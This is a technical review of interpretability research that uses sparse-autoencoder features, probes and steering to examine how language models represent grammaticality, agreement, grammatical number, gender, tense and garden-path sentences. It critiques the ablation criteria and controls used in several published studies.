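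Part of the explanation is that a language model predicts each word from the words before it, so the low probability of "annoys" after "The cats" depends only on "The cats". Activations on those two words are the same in both sentences and cancel out of the sensitivity score, so the score depends only on the verb and what follows. But the selected features may also be active on "The cats", and ablating them there changes the probability of the shared words equally in both sentences. This can help a feature set meet the effect criterion while making it fail the stability criterion.

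The study shows that the selected features do more than respond to errors. But the likelihood of a well-formed sentence doesn't measure its content, so the study doesn't show whether the features also carry information about topic or sentiment. They might instead reflect how common the words are or how predictable the text is.

### Whether the criteria are too strict

The preference criterion is stricter than its description suggests. Substituting the definitions gives

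$$D' = (\Delta_{\text{bad}} - \Delta_{\text{good}}) - \big(L(\text{good}) - L(\text{bad})\big)$$

The left-hand bracket is the difference that the criterion should measure. The right-hand bracket is the model's original preference for the grammatical sentence. For $D'$ to be positive, the ablation has to overcome that whole preference, not just affect ungrammatical sentences more than grammatical ones.

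For determiner–noun agreement in GPT-2, the ablation raised the scores of ungrammatical sentences by 0.140 more than those of well-formed ones. The published values imply an original preference of 0.661, so $D'$ was −0.521 and the phenomenon failed the test. A true error detector might fail in the same way, because it would become active only at the error, too late to change the probability of the wrong word. In "Many girls insulted herself", only the full stop follows the error, so ablating the detector could change only the full stop's probability.

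The same condition is too easy to meet when the model's average preference is already wrong. In GPT-2, $D'$ was positive for eight phenomena, but for seven of them it would have been positive without any ablation. (A few pairs with large differences can make the average preference wrong even if the model gets most pairs right.) The ablation reversed the preference only for the eighth, the filler–gap dependency. The statistical test avoids this problem because the original preference cancels when the targeted pass is compared with the control. The published values for binding, which concerns words such as "himself", do not fit the formula, so at least one of them is probably wrong.

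The stability criterion has a different flaw, which is that it rejects any significant difference from the control, even when the candidate features have the smaller side effect. Irregular forms failed for this reason, although ablating the candidate features had an effect of 0.016 on well-formed sentences, compared with 0.029 for random features. BLiMP's test portion has hundreds of pairs per phenomenon, enough to make very small differences significant. A better criterion would require the confidence interval for $\Delta_{\text{good}}$ to lie within the tolerance.

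The tolerance of 0.05 corresponds to a change of about 5% in a sentence's probability. This is strict, since even random features exceeded it for one phenomenon in GPT-2. But the candidate features changed well-formed sentences by more than 0.1 in eight of the 13 phenomena, so most of the results would still fail if the tolerance were doubled.

Hardy and Padó also lowered the significance threshold to 0.00025 to correct for multiple tests. This makes the effect and preference criteria harder to meet, since they require a significant difference, but makes the stability criterion easier to meet, since it requires that there be no significant difference. With the usual threshold of 0.05, even fewer phenomena could have met the stability criterion.

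Testing four layers is lenient because it gives each criterion four chances to be met. However, requiring all three criteria to be met at the same layer is strict if the model spreads information about errors over several layers, as Hardy and Padó suggest it may. The Gemma SAEs were Matryoshka SAEs and the others were Top-K. Cho and colleagues found that the effects of ablation differ more between SAE families than between model sizes within a family, so the differences between Gemma and Qwen in the table may come from the SAEs.

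A second training run might also yield different candidates. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained Top-K SAEs on GPT-2 several times with different random starting points. Of the 50 features whose ablation did the most damage, an average of 47 had no close match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 random features. Hardy and Padó ranked features by activation, not ablation damage, so their candidates may be more stable.

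Determiner–noun agreement would probably pass under looser criteria. Its features had a significant effect on ungrammatical sentences, about four times their effect on well-formed sentences, which was just within the tolerance. Determiner–noun agreement is the best candidate in GPT-2, but the evidence is weak because it depends on choosing both the layer and the criteria after seeing the results. Subject–verb agreement would still fail under any reasonable version of the stability criterion.

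The criteria are too lenient in one respect. BLiMP contrasts "The truck has clearly tipped over" with the ungrammatical "The truck has ever tipped over". A feature for the word "ever" would get a high sensitivity score on such pairs and be inactive in the grammatical sentence, so it could meet all three criteria without detecting an error. To rule this out, a researcher would have to ablate the feature in sentences where "ever" is correct, such as "No truck has ever tipped over".

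### Reading grammaticality with a probe

Probes give a more positive picture. Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear Representations of Grammaticality in Neural Language Models*, tested whether a single direction separates grammatical from ungrammatical sentences in 25 models with between 14 million and 14 billion parameters. Their probe is the difference between the average activations of the two groups:

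$$\theta = \mu_{\text{good}} - \mu_{\text{bad}}$$

Each probe classified a sentence as grammatical if $\theta \cdot x$ was positive, where $x$ is the centred activation at the sentence's last token in the final layer. A probe counted as successful on a dataset if it was significantly more accurate than probes trained on shuffled labels and beat them by at least five percentage points. Probes trained on examples from the linguistics literature succeeded on 13% of BLiMP's 67 datasets in the smallest model and on 94% in the largest.

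To separate grammar from plausibility, Li and Kim used SCaMP, a set of minimal pairs from *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks* (2023). SCaMP has a plausible and an implausible version, which share sentence structures but use different words. In the implausible version, verbs have subjects or objects that make no sense with them. When probes trained on plausible sentences were tested on implausible ones, accuracy fell by only 1.06 percentage points on average, and by at most 4.34 points in any model. Probes that detected any kind of oddness should do badly on this test, because even the grammatical sentences in the implausible version are odd. Accuracy was modest, with successful probes in five of the strongest models averaging about 67% on English, where guessing would give 50%.

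The separation was not complete. About 11% of tests in which a grammar probe had to classify sentences by another property, such as truth or plausibility, were successful, compared with 56% of tests across different grammatical datasets. Li and Kim therefore removed the shared part. If $\phi$ is the direction for a property such as plausibility, the corrected probe is

$$\theta_\phi = \theta - \frac{\theta \cdot \phi}{\|\phi\|^2}\,\phi$$

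The corrected probes performed almost as well as the originals. When $\phi$ was instead the average direction of other grammar probes, performance collapsed, which suggests the probes rely mainly on a signal for grammar.

Wang, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models*, reached a similar result with a different method. They trained probes to distinguish ordinary sentences from copies with inserted, deleted or shuffled words. The probes were better than the model's probabilities at identifying ungrammatical sentences, but worse at identifying implausible ones.

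### Why a readable signal may have no feature of its own

A probe can combine features so that their unwanted parts cancel, whereas ablation removes each feature whole. Suppose the first coordinate of an activation represents grammaticality and the second represents plausibility. A probe with weights (1, 0) recovers grammaticality perfectly. If the SAE has learned the directions (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6), it represents the activation (1.6, 0.6) with feature values of 1.5 and 0.5. Ablating either feature changes both coordinates, and ablating both features sets both coordinates to zero, so no choice of features to ablate removes grammaticality alone.

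The signal may also be too widely spread for a small ablation to remove. Wang and colleagues found that a probe using only 0.01% of a model's neurons, about ten, worked well on BLiMP, and that even randomly chosen neurons carried a usable signal. Ablating 15 features at one layer probably leaves much of the signal in place.

Finally, the model may make little use of the direction that a probe reads. In *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, Shafran and Geva (2026) measured how strongly small changes to the activations affect the output of four models. Sensitivity was concentrated in the equivalent of about 1% of the available dimensions, and these dimensions varied with context. Restricting probes to the sensitive directions improved steering by 17–118% and reduced detection accuracy by only 3%. A probe can therefore be accurate whether or not its direction has much effect on the output.

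In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) compared the best directions for detecting truthfulness and sentiment with the best directions for steering them. They tested a range of directions, from one that adjusts for the variation within each group to the plain difference between the group averages, and held the side effect on unrelated text constant. In 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept, the best directions for steering were closer to the plain difference than the best directions for detection were. Li and Kim's probe is a plain difference, so it may be a better starting point for an intervention than most probes. Neither Li and Kim nor Wang and colleagues changed the activations, so it is unknown whether moving along the direction would change the likelihood of ungrammatical sentences without affecting well-formed ones.

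## Number, gender and tense: features that are both grammar and content

A grammatical error often leaves the meaning of a sentence intact, so it is reasonable to look for features that respond only to errors. Number and tense are harder cases because one form carries both grammar and meaning, as the past-tense ending does in "The shop closed at noon". The ending of "teachers" requires the verb "are" and also means that there is more than one teacher. If ablating a plural feature changes both the verb and the model's answer to "How many teachers were there?", the SAE may still have found the right feature.

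Linguists generally treat this pairing as normal. *Semantic properties of English nominal pluralization* (2022) compares two families of theories and finds that both describe the plural as a change of form that adds the meaning "more than one". But the pairing has exceptions, and so does the pairing of tense with time:

| Sentence | Form | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| The scissors are on the desk. | plural | one object |
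| The furniture is new. | singular | usually several objects |
| Do you have children? | plural | one child is enough for a "yes" |
| The train leaves tomorrow. | present | a future event |
| If I won the lottery, I would retire. | past | an imagined event |

Words whose grammatical number does not match their meaning could show whether a feature tracks form or meaning. A feature for plural agreement should be active on "scissors" and inactive on "furniture", while a feature for "more than one thing" should do the opposite.

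For ordinary nouns, it helps to measure two aspects of content. The first is how many things the text describes, which we expect to change along with the verb. The second is something that number does not determine, such as topic. In the teachers example, the topic changed from a school to a film, which the double role of the plural can't explain.

Gender is sometimes purely grammatical and sometimes part of a sentence's content. In German, the word for "table" is masculine and the word for "lamp" is feminine, though neither gender describes the object. But replacing "he" with "she" changes who the sentence is about.

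### Grammatical features shared across languages

Brinkmann and colleagues looked for features for number, gender, tense and other grammatical properties in 23 languages. They trained one SAE for Llama-3-8B and one for Aya-23-8B on 250 million tokens of mostly English text. For each property and language, they used attribution patching to estimate every feature's influence on a probe, and listed the 32 most influential features. The lists for one property overlapped by up to 50% between languages. One feature was among the most influential in all 15 languages that mark grammatical gender.

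They called a feature multilingual if it was on the lists of at least two languages. Ablating all the multilingual features lowered the average performance of Llama 3's probes to 61%, which they describe as near chance, although guessing between two equally common values would give 50%. Ablating only the most widely shared quarter lowered it to 64%, so this smaller group accounted for most of the drop.

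The ablation is weak evidence about how the model uses these features, because the probes and the SAEs were at the same layer. Brinkmann and colleagues also chose the features for their influence on the probes and reported no matched random control. The result is more informative about whether languages share features, because the probes depended more on the multilingual features than on those from a single language's list.

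Some features influenced the probes for two different properties. The average overlap between the multilingual features for two values, such as "past" and "plural", was 13.9%, but "singular" and "masculine" shared 40.6%. Brinkmann and colleagues attribute the higher overlap to words that express both, such as the French pronoun "il", which becomes "elle" in the feminine and "ils" in the plural. The overlap may therefore reflect how these languages work rather than a fault in the SAE.

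### Translations with one feature changed

To see whether the features affect generated text, Brinkmann and colleagues steered them during translation between English, French, German and Turkish. For each property, they hand-picked the feature with the most interpretable activations. At each step of the translation, they set the feature at the last token to a multiple of its highest recorded activation and left the reconstruction error in place. They then gave the finished translation to the unmodified model and checked whether the probe's label had changed. In tests of 64 sentences each, steering a single feature often changed the number, gender or tense, but for some properties it often failed.

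Brinkmann and colleagues measured selectivity as the share of translations in which no other grammar probe's label changed, and they found that these labels rarely changed. However, they did not check whether the rest of the meaning stayed the same. If steering the plural feature turned "The scientist discovers a planet" into a French sentence about several doctors who buy a house, the edit would count as fully selective as long as the gender and tense stayed the same. An edit that did nothing would also count as selective. The researchers scored translations against reference translations only for the unmodified models.

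A check on meaning would have to allow for the changes that the edit should cause, since "the scientists" describes more people than "the scientist". The test sentences come in pairs that differ in only one property, so a researcher could compare the edited translation of the singular sentence with the unedited translation of the plural one. Any difference in content between the two would be a candidate side effect, which the researcher could compare with the effect of steering a random feature.

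A follow-up study, *Steering Language Models in Multi-Token Generation* (Klerings, Brinkmann and colleagues, 2025), found that steering for grammar can change the topic. It steered tense and aspect in Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, using directions derived from labelled sentences instead of an SAE. Aspect distinguishes "she drives" from "she is driving" and "she has driven". When the models wrote a sentence on any subject, steering produced the intended tense without degenerate text in 94–96% of cases, and the intended aspect in 51–66%.

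Their selectivity score again used only the other grammar probe, but it counted only successful edits, so an edit that did nothing would score zero. In the outputs, they found that steering could shift the topic or make the text degenerate, depending on the strength, location and duration of the steering. Tense does not determine topic, so its double role as form and meaning can't explain the topic shift. Overlap between the tense and aspect directions can't explain the side effects either, because their cosine similarity was 0.02, about the typical size for two random directions in a space of about 4,000 dimensions. A tense direction can be orthogonal to an aspect direction and still have a component along the gradient of a topic readout.

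### From a plural noun to a plural verb

In *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026) traced how Pythia-70M carries grammatical number from a noun to its verb. They trained SAEs on what each part of a layer adds to the residual stream. A feature they call "plural noun" comes from the feed-forward part of the first layer, which processes each token separately. It is active on words such as "dogs". Another, "say a plural verb", comes from the attention part of the last layer. It is active at the end of the prompt and promotes plural verbs.

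To test for a path between them, the researchers used pairs such as "The dog that the woman sees" and "The dogs that the woman sees". In the plural sentence, they set the noun feature to its value in the singular sentence and recorded the activation $E$ of the verb feature. The strength of the path is

$$\text{strength} = \frac{E_{\text{edited}} - E_{\text{plural}}}{E_{\text{singular}} - E_{\text{plural}}}$$

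If the verb feature has a value of 8 in the plural sentence and 0 in the singular one, and the edit lowers it from 8 to 2, the strength is 0.75. The average measured strength was also 0.75. A single attention head, which copies information from the noun to the last token, accounted for 56% of the link.

A second route passes through the word after the noun, here "that", similar to the clause-boundary pathway that Marks and colleagues found. This route can also interfere with agreement. After "The boys that the mother", the next verb should agree with "mother", but a feature on this route stays active on later tokens because "boys" is plural. Removing the feature from the last token shifted the model's predictions further toward singular verbs.

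Nearly all the noun features that mattered were active on plurals. Pythia apparently treats the singular as a default, and the most important effect of a plural noun was to suppress a feature that otherwise promotes singular verbs. Solinsky and Pakhomov found the same asymmetry when they trained SAEs on the embeddings of Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B, the vectors these models assign to tokens before the first layer. Only one of the features they identified was active on singulars. An ablation study of "The teacher" might therefore find no singular feature to remove, but this would not show that the model lacks information about number.

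### What a verb score leaves out

Most studies of agreement use a few verbs, but Solinsky and Pakhomov combined 367 pairs of verb forms into one score because a single pair can mislead. For example, "is" and "are" also begin progressive forms such as "are running", so a feature for aspect can affect a readout that should measure number.

The score also penalises side effects, falling if an edit changes the total probability of a verb's two forms or of all words that are not verbs. These penalties favour features that change only the verb's number, but a low score could mean either a weak effect or a strong effect with large side effects. It would be useful to report the penalised changes separately, because they come close to measuring the edit's effect on content. If an edit made "teach" and "teaches" less likely and "film" and "films" more likely, it would probably have changed what the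 sentence is about.

Such side effects are plausible because several of Pythia's plural features respond to particular kinds of things. One is strongest on words for people and organisations, such as "women" and "companies", another on words for objects, such as "lamps" and "trucks", and a third on words about art, learning and religion, such as "poems" and "saints". Editing any one of the three alone removed more than half of the difference in verb preference between singular and plural sentences in one dataset. Ablating the first could plausibly also make the model less likely to write about people, but the study did not measure this.

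English itself may be one reason for these mixed features. According to *Making sense of spoken plurals* (2022), the difference between singular and plural word vectors varies systematically with the kind of noun. The vector for a known plural can be written as

$$v_{\text{plural}} = v_{\text{singular}} + v_{\text{shift for this kind of noun}} + \text{error}$$

where the error is the meaning peculiar to that plural. A dictionary with separate plural features for people and objects could be an accurate description of such vectors.

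Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect that their SAEs also contribute to the division by splitting some features unnecessarily, since they found groups of features with almost identical effects. In both Gemma and Llama, by contrast, a single plural feature had the largest effect in all three datasets they tested. Larger models may therefore have a more general plural feature, although its effect on verbs does not show whether it also carries other content.

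Another feature strongly promoted plural verbs when the researchers set it to a high value at the end of a prompt. But in ordinary sentences, its activation followed the noun inside the relative clause, so the model did not use it for agreement with the main subject. A feature's effect on verbs is therefore not enough to show that the model uses it for that agreement.

### When random vectors pass the same test

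Solinsky and Pakhomov also tried to find out how the attention head locates the subject. They expected the head's query vector at the last token to contain a feature that matches it with subjects. They ablated each of the 1,024 features of an SAE trained on the head's query and key vectors, and 11.04% of the ablations (about 113) weakened the link between the noun and verb features by more than half.

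They then repeated the test with 1,024 random vectors, and 11.62% of them had the same effect. Without this control, they could have reported more than a hundred features that help the model find the subject. Instead, they concluded that these SAEs were useless for explaining attention and stopped analysing them. The noun and verb features come from other SAEs, so this result does not affect the path between them.

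The small size of the query space may partly explain the result. Query vectors in Pythia-70M have 64 dimensions, so the dot product of a random direction with a gradient of length 1 is typically about 0.125, compared with 0.044 in the 512-dimensional residual stream. Arbitrary edits to a query should therefore have larger effects, and a threshold that looks strict elsewhere may be easy to pass here.

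### German articles

A German article expresses gender, case and number in one short word:

| | Nominative | Accusative | Dative | Genitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine | der | den | dem | des |
| Neuter | das | das | dem | des |
| Feminine | die | die | der | der |
| Plural | die | die | den | der |

In German, case often determines who does what. "Der Hund beißt den Mann" means that the dog bites the man, and "Den Hund beißt der Mann" means that the man bites the dog. Swapping "der" and "den" therefore changes the grammatical form and can also change the answer to "Who bit whom?" The article "der" can also mark a masculine subject, a feminine indirect object or a plural possessor.

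Drechsel, Bytyqi and Herbold (2026), in *Understanding or Memorizing?*, studied the singular articles in six language models, so number stayed fixed. They changed the models' weights rather than SAE features. For one combination of gender and case, their method compares the weight changes that would favour the correct article with those that would favour another, and learns a single direction for swapping the two. They applied each update as strongly as they could while keeping at least 99% of the model's general language performance.

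The table shows two updates to GermanBERT, both trained to replace "der" with another article before feminine genitive nouns. The numbers are percentage-point increases in the probability of the new article.

| Context | "der" to "die" | "der" to "des" |
|---|---|---|
| Feminine genitive | 1.85 | 3.70 |
| Feminine dative | 1.40 | 0.08 |
| Masculine nominative | 0.66 | 0.25 |
| Text with few cues to gender or case | 0.18 | 0.07 |

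The update towards "des" had little effect outside its own context, but the one towards "die" also affected other contexts. Grammar could explain part of this effect. The researchers trained the update on a change from genitive to accusative, and a general shift towards the accusative would also turn the feminine dative "der" into "die". It would not turn the masculine "der" into "die", because the masculine accusative article is "den". The increase of 0.66 in the masculine nominative therefore suggests that the update acts partly on the word "der" itself.

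Updates for the same pair of articles also affected many of the same weights. Drechsel and colleagues compared the 1,000 most affected weights of each update. For updates that swapped the same two articles, the highest overlap between any two averaged 75–90% across models, depending on the articles, compared with 38.9% for a control group with different articles. They conclude that the models rely at least partly on memorised associations between articles and contexts, not only on rules for gender and case. The largest model, with about 3 billion parameters, showed less of this spread.

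The shared weights are weaker evidence for memorisation than the masculine nominative result. All the updates in a group raise and lower the probabilities of the same two words, so they might share weights even if the model represented gender and case separately. The control group used different words, so it can't rule this out.

Researchers should test an SAE feature in every context where the word it affects occurs, because a feature that replaces "der" with "die" before masculine subjects might represent feminine gender, plural number or just the word "die".

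### Shared units for agreement, and for word meaning

Different kinds of agreement may share parts of a model. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues (2025) tested this in seven models with 1.5 to 7.2 billion parameters. Their units are single coordinates of the residual stream, not SAE features. For each of the 67 sets of minimal pairs in BLiMP, they selected the 1% of units whose activation strength differed most between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences.

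Ablating these units lowered the models' accuracy on new pairs by an average of 7.61 percentage points, compared with 1.68 for random units. These averages cover all of BLiMP, not just agreement, and the drop ranged from 0.76 points in DeepSeek to 20.91 in Gemma. The gap between these units and random ones was smaller when the researchers ablated 5% of units (15.17 against 12.72 points) and when they replaced activations with an average instead of zero (7.88 against 5.82).

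The sets of units for subject–verb, determiner–noun and anaphor agreement overlapped by 15–23% with one another, but by only 6–8% with the sets for other grammatical phenomena. Kryvosheieva and colleagues conclude that agreement is a meaningful category for these models, though they describe their evidence as mainly correlational. They ablated the units for each phenomenon but did not test whether the shared units in particular support several kinds of agreement.

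To compare agreement with content, they also replaced a noun or verb in a grammatical sentence with another of similar length and frequency, which changed the meaning but left the sentence grammatical. They then selected the units that responded most to the replacement. These overlapped with the agreement units by 13.33%. The researchers take this as a sign that the agreement units are mainly syntactic, because different kinds of agreement overlap somewhat more with each other. But 13.33% is close to the bottom of the range for kinds of agreement, and well above the overlap between agreement and other grammatical phenomena. Many of the units that respond to agreement errors thus seem to respond to a change of word as well, as we'd expect if number is partly a matter of meaning.

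### Two indices for linguistic features

In *LinguaLens*, Jing, Yao and colleagues (2025) searched Llama-3.1-8B for SAE features that match 145 linguistic phenomena in English and Chinese, from past tense to politeness. For each phenomenon they wrote 50 sentences that contain it and 50 edited versions that do not.

Their first index, Feature Representation Confidence (FRC), uses only activations. It combines the probability $PS$ that adding the phenomenon switches an inactive feature on with the probability $PN$ that removing it switches an active feature off:

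$$\text{FRC} = \frac{2\,PS\,PN}{PS + PN}$$

The second, Feature Intervention Confidence (FIC), measures the effects of setting a feature to zero or to 10. The language model GPT-4o judges whether the phenomenon has become less or more prominent in the output, and FIC compares the success rates with those of random features from the same layer.

For past tense, setting the features to 10 succeeded in 12% of cases, against 4% for random features. Setting them to zero succeeded in 48%, against 44%. The normalised effects are

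$$E_{\text{enhance}} = \frac{12 - 4}{100 - 4} \approx 0.083 \qquad E_{\text{ablate}} = \frac{48 - 44}{48} \approx 0.083$$

and FIC is their harmonic mean, 8.3 on a scale where 100 is the maximum. Since each rate comes from about 50 runs, a difference of 4 points is only about two runs. By contrast, the average FRC for English features of word form was 0.75 out of 1. As in earlier studies, features that detected a phenomenon well did not necessarily control it.

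Neither index measures selectivity. GPT-4o judged only the target phenomenon, so a past-tense feature that also changed the topic would get the same FIC as one that did not. When Jing and colleagues examined outputs by hand, they noticed that ablating a feature for similes also made a description of winter less vivid.

The sentence pairs behind FRC have a related problem. Jing and colleagues required each edited sentence to stay true in the same circumstances as the original. Passive edits can meet this requirement, because "The cat ate the fish" and "The fish was eaten by the cat" describe the same event, but edits to number or tense can meet it only by breaking the grammar. Their example for plural nouns changes "I like these books" to "I like these book", so a feature that switches off after this edit could be responding to the plural form, to the idea of several books or to the sentence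 being grammatical.

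## Garden-path sentences: the next word and the comprehension question

A garden-path sentence suggests one grammatical analysis and then rules it out. In "While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods", "the deer" first looks like the object of "hunted". But "ran" needs a subject, and only "the deer" can fill that role. The sentence therefore means that the deer ran into the woods while the man was hunting something unspecified.

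The grammatical readout is the model's next-word prediction after "While the man hunted the deer". A comma fits the reading in which the deer is the object of "hunted", and a verb such as "ran" or "was" fits the one in which the deer is the subject of a new clause. The content readout is the model's answer to "Did the man hunt the deer?" after the complete sentence. Researchers count "no" as correct, although human readers often answer "yes".

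The evidence so far suggests that the two readouts depend on largely different features, even though both depend on the role of "the deer" and we'd expect a feature that represents this role to affect both.

### Features behind the next word

Hanna and Mueller (2024), in *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, studied two small models, Pythia-70M and Gemma-2-2B, using public SAEs. They used 24 sentences of each of three types:

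| Beginning | Continuation for the misleading reading | Continuation for the other reading |
|---|---|---|
| After the politician signed the bill | , | was |
| The guitarist knew the song | . | was |
| The woman brought the mail | . | was |

Their readout was the probability of the punctuation mark minus the probability of "was". To check it, they replaced the verb with one that allows only one reading ("rejected" needs an object and "arrived" can't have one), and the probabilities changed accordingly. With the original verbs, the comma was more probable than "was" after "signed the bill" and less probable after "knew the song" in both models. The researchers dropped the third type from most later analyses because Pythia gave both continuations a low probability.

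To find the features behind this preference, the researchers used the attribution method of Marks and colleagues and kept every feature whose estimated effect exceeded a threshold. This left 65 features for the "signed" sentences and 155 for the "knew" sentences in Pythia, and 182 and 179 in Gemma. The researchers labelled the features by hand. Most of those in early layers respond to a single word, such as "the". Some in later layers respond to grammatical roles, including objects, subjects of embedded clauses and the ends of subordinate clauses.

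Steering confirmed that the labelled features affect the next word. In the "signed" sentences, the researchers set Pythia's subject features to 2 and its object features to zero at the last noun, and also changed the features for the ends of clauses. This switched the preference from the comma to "was", while steering the same number of random features had no effect. The result held on nearly 8,000 further sentences of each type. In Gemma, the edit to the "knew" sentences lowered the probability of "was" to about one in a billion, but raised the probability of the full stop to only 0.4%. Almost all the probability went to other words, which suggests that the edit did more than change the reading.

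Hanna and Mueller also asked whether Pythia represents both readings at once. On ambiguous beginnings, more than half of the features for each reading were active on average. The selection method guaranteed some activity, because a feature that is never active has an estimated effect of zero. But the two averages add up to more than 100%, which is possible only if some sentences activated features for both readings.

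### Features behind the answer

For the comprehension test, the researchers wrote two questions for each sentence, one answered "yes" and one answered "no". After "The boy fed the chicken smiled", for example, the questions were "Did the boy smile?" and "Did the boy feed the chicken?" A model that always gives the same answer scores 50%, and Pythia did that. Gemma scored 83.3% on the "knew" sentences and 70.9% on the "signed" sentences, so the rest of the analysis used only Gemma.

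The researchers repeated the search for features, this time using the probability of "Yes" minus that of "No" as the readout. They measured the overlap between the two lists as the number of shared features divided by the number on at least one list. The overlap was 0% for the "knew" sentences and 0.2% for the "signed" sentences. The features with the largest effects on the answer had little to do with grammar. Many promoted "Yes" or "No" in general, including features that respond to phrases such as "Certainly" and "Of course".

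Ablation gives more direct evidence than overlap. The researchers ablated the ten next-word features that most strongly favoured one reading and measured accuracy on the questions:

| Ablated features | "Knew" questions | "Signed" questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 83.3% | 70.9% |
| "Knew" features for the misleading reading | 83.3% | 70.9% |
| "Knew" features for the other reading | 83.3% | 75.0% |
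| "Signed" features for the misleading reading | 85.4% | 72.9% |
| "Signed" features for the other reading | 83.3% | 70.9% |
| "Brought" features for the misleading reading | 83.3% | 79.2% |
| "Brought" features for the other reading | 83.3% | 60.4% |

Ablating features selected on the same type of sentence changed accuracy by at most one question out of the 48 of each type, or 2 percentage points. The largest changes came from features selected on the "brought" sentences. Ablating those for the misleading reading raised the number of correct answers to the "signed" questions by four, and ablating those for the other reading lowered it by five. We would expect changes in these directions if the features contributed to comprehension. However, even if no answers changed other than the five lost, a sign test would give a p-value of about 0.06, and this is the largest change in 12 comparisons.

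More seriously, the selected features explain little of Gemma's choice of next word. When the researchers kept only these features and those in the first three layers, the model recovered 23% of its preference in the "signed" sentences and 7% in the "knew" sentences. The features behind the rest of the preference could also affect the answer.

### An abandoned reading that affects later text

In a later study of much larger models, *Language Models Keep Abandoned Analyses*, Ding (2026) also found that the two kinds of readout diverge. Ding examined how a complete garden-path sentence affects the sentence after it, testing 24 open models with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, 22 of them in the main experiments. Ding used no SAE and edited no individual features.

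The way the model computes activations gives us reason to expect an effect. Those at "the deer" depend only on the words up to that point, so they are the same whether the sentence continues with "ran" or with a clause in which the man does hunt the deer. At later tokens, the model can retrieve information from these activations or from those at "ran into the woods", which it computes after the object reading has failed.

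Ding followed each garden-path sentence with the beginning of another, such as "While the nurse washed", and took two measurements. The first measures how strongly the model favours treating the next noun as an object:

$$L = \log P(\text{washed the baby,}) - \log P(\text{washed, the baby})$$

The second is the surprisal of the verb that rules out the object reading:

$$S = -\log P(\text{cried} \mid \text{While the nurse washed the baby})$$

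A high $S$ means the model gave "cried" a low probability, presumably because it treated "the baby" as an object. Both $L$ and $S$ are grammatical readouts. Ding compares $L$ to producing a sentence and $S$ to understanding one.

A simple comparison with "While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods" would mix the effect of the abandoned reading with that of the missing comma. Ding therefore also used sentences with a verb that can't take an object. The values of $L$ in this example are invented:

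| First sentence | $L$ in the next sentence |
|---|---|
| While the man hunted the deer ran into the woods. | 1.5 |
| While the man slept the deer ran into the woods. | 0.6 |
| While the man hunted, the deer ran into the woods. | 0.4 |
| While the man slept, the deer ran into the woods. | 0.2 |

Compared with "slept", "hunted" raises $L$ by 0.9 without the comma but by only 0.2 with it. The difference, 0.7, is the part of the effect that requires both a missing comma and a verb that can take an object. Ding calls this the residue of the abandoned reading.

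The measured residue in $L$ averaged 0.72 nats, which roughly doubles the odds that the model treats the next noun as an object. This was 76% of the effect of a sentence in which the deer really is the object, "While the man hunted the deer it ran into the woods". The residue was positive in all 22 models, and its confidence interval excluded zero in 21. On sentences that Ding held back, the residue was smaller, with a median of 0.36 nats, but again positive in every model.

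Alternatively, the models may merely learn that the writer omits commas. To test this, Ding used "While the man hunted they ran into the woods", where "they" can't be an object. After the same correction for the verb, the garden-path sentence still raised $L$ by 0.47 nats more than this one. About two thirds of the residue therefore depends on a noun that could be an object.

In $S$, the residue averaged only 0.05 nats and was negative in some models. Ding attributes this to an opposing effect, adaptation towards the correct reading. The more surprising "ran" was in the first sentence, the less the model favoured an object in the next one. To test this directly, Ding kept the beginning of each sentence fixed and varied only its continuation. More surprising continuations lowered the residue in $S$ in the three models where the earlier analysis had predicted it, and made almost no difference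 in the other two.

The adaptation also appears in text the models write. After a garden-path sentence, up to 29% of completions were themselves garden-path sentences without a comma. In seven of the eight Llama and Qwen models that Ding sampled, these garden-path completions made completions with an object less common after a garden-path sentence than after the version with a comma. Without these completions, objects were more common after the garden-path sentence in all 12 models sampled.

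### Separating the effects by token position

To locate the two effects, Ding replaced the activations at "the deer" in every layer with those from the version with a comma, in which the deer is already the subject. The model then recomputed the rest of the sentence. Ding had it process the next sentence using the new activations at "the deer", at "ran into the woods" or at both, with the original ones elsewhere. Ding made the same replacement in the "slept" sentences and subtracted its effect, to correct for information about the comma.

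The table shows five of the nine models. The middle columns give the share of the residue in $L$ that remained, and the last two give the change in the residue in $S$, in nats.

| Model | $L$, noun replaced | $L$, main clause replaced | $S$, noun replaced | $S$, main clause replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-1.4B | 65% | 85% | −0.26 | +0.22 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 28% | 103% | −0.83 | +1.33 |
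| Qwen3-8B-Base | 71% | 96% | −1.11 | +2.00 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 1% | 194% | −0.72 | +1.55 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 1% | 189% | −0.79 | +1.46 |

In the two largest models, replacing the activations at "the deer" removed almost all of the residue in $L$. Replacing the activations in the main clause nearly doubled the residue, probably by removing the adaptation that had partly offset it. In $S$, the two replacements had large effects in opposite directions in every model, so the average residue was small because the contributions from the two positions largely cancelled.

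As a control, Ding replaced the activations at "the deer" with those from the same garden-path sentence preceded by an unrelated sentence. Between 70% and 111% of the residue remained, so the change of reading, not the replacement itself, had removed it earlier.

An SAE study could miss this separation, because a feature has the same decoder direction at every token and researchers often ablate it at all of them. If $g_t$ is the gradient of a readout with respect to the activation at token $t$, the first-order rule gives

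$$\Delta m \approx -\sum_t f_i(x_t)\,(v_i \cdot g_t)$$

Suppose that a feature has an activation of 2 on both "deer" and "ran", and that its dot products with the gradients are 0.4 and −0.4. Ablating it on "deer" changes the readout by −0.8, and ablating it on "ran" changes it by +0.8. Ablating it on both changes nothing, so the feature would look irrelevant. Ablating a feature everywhere can also make it look entangled. If it affects grammar only through "deer" and content only through "ran", ablating it everywhere moves both readouts, although editing it at either token alone would move only one.

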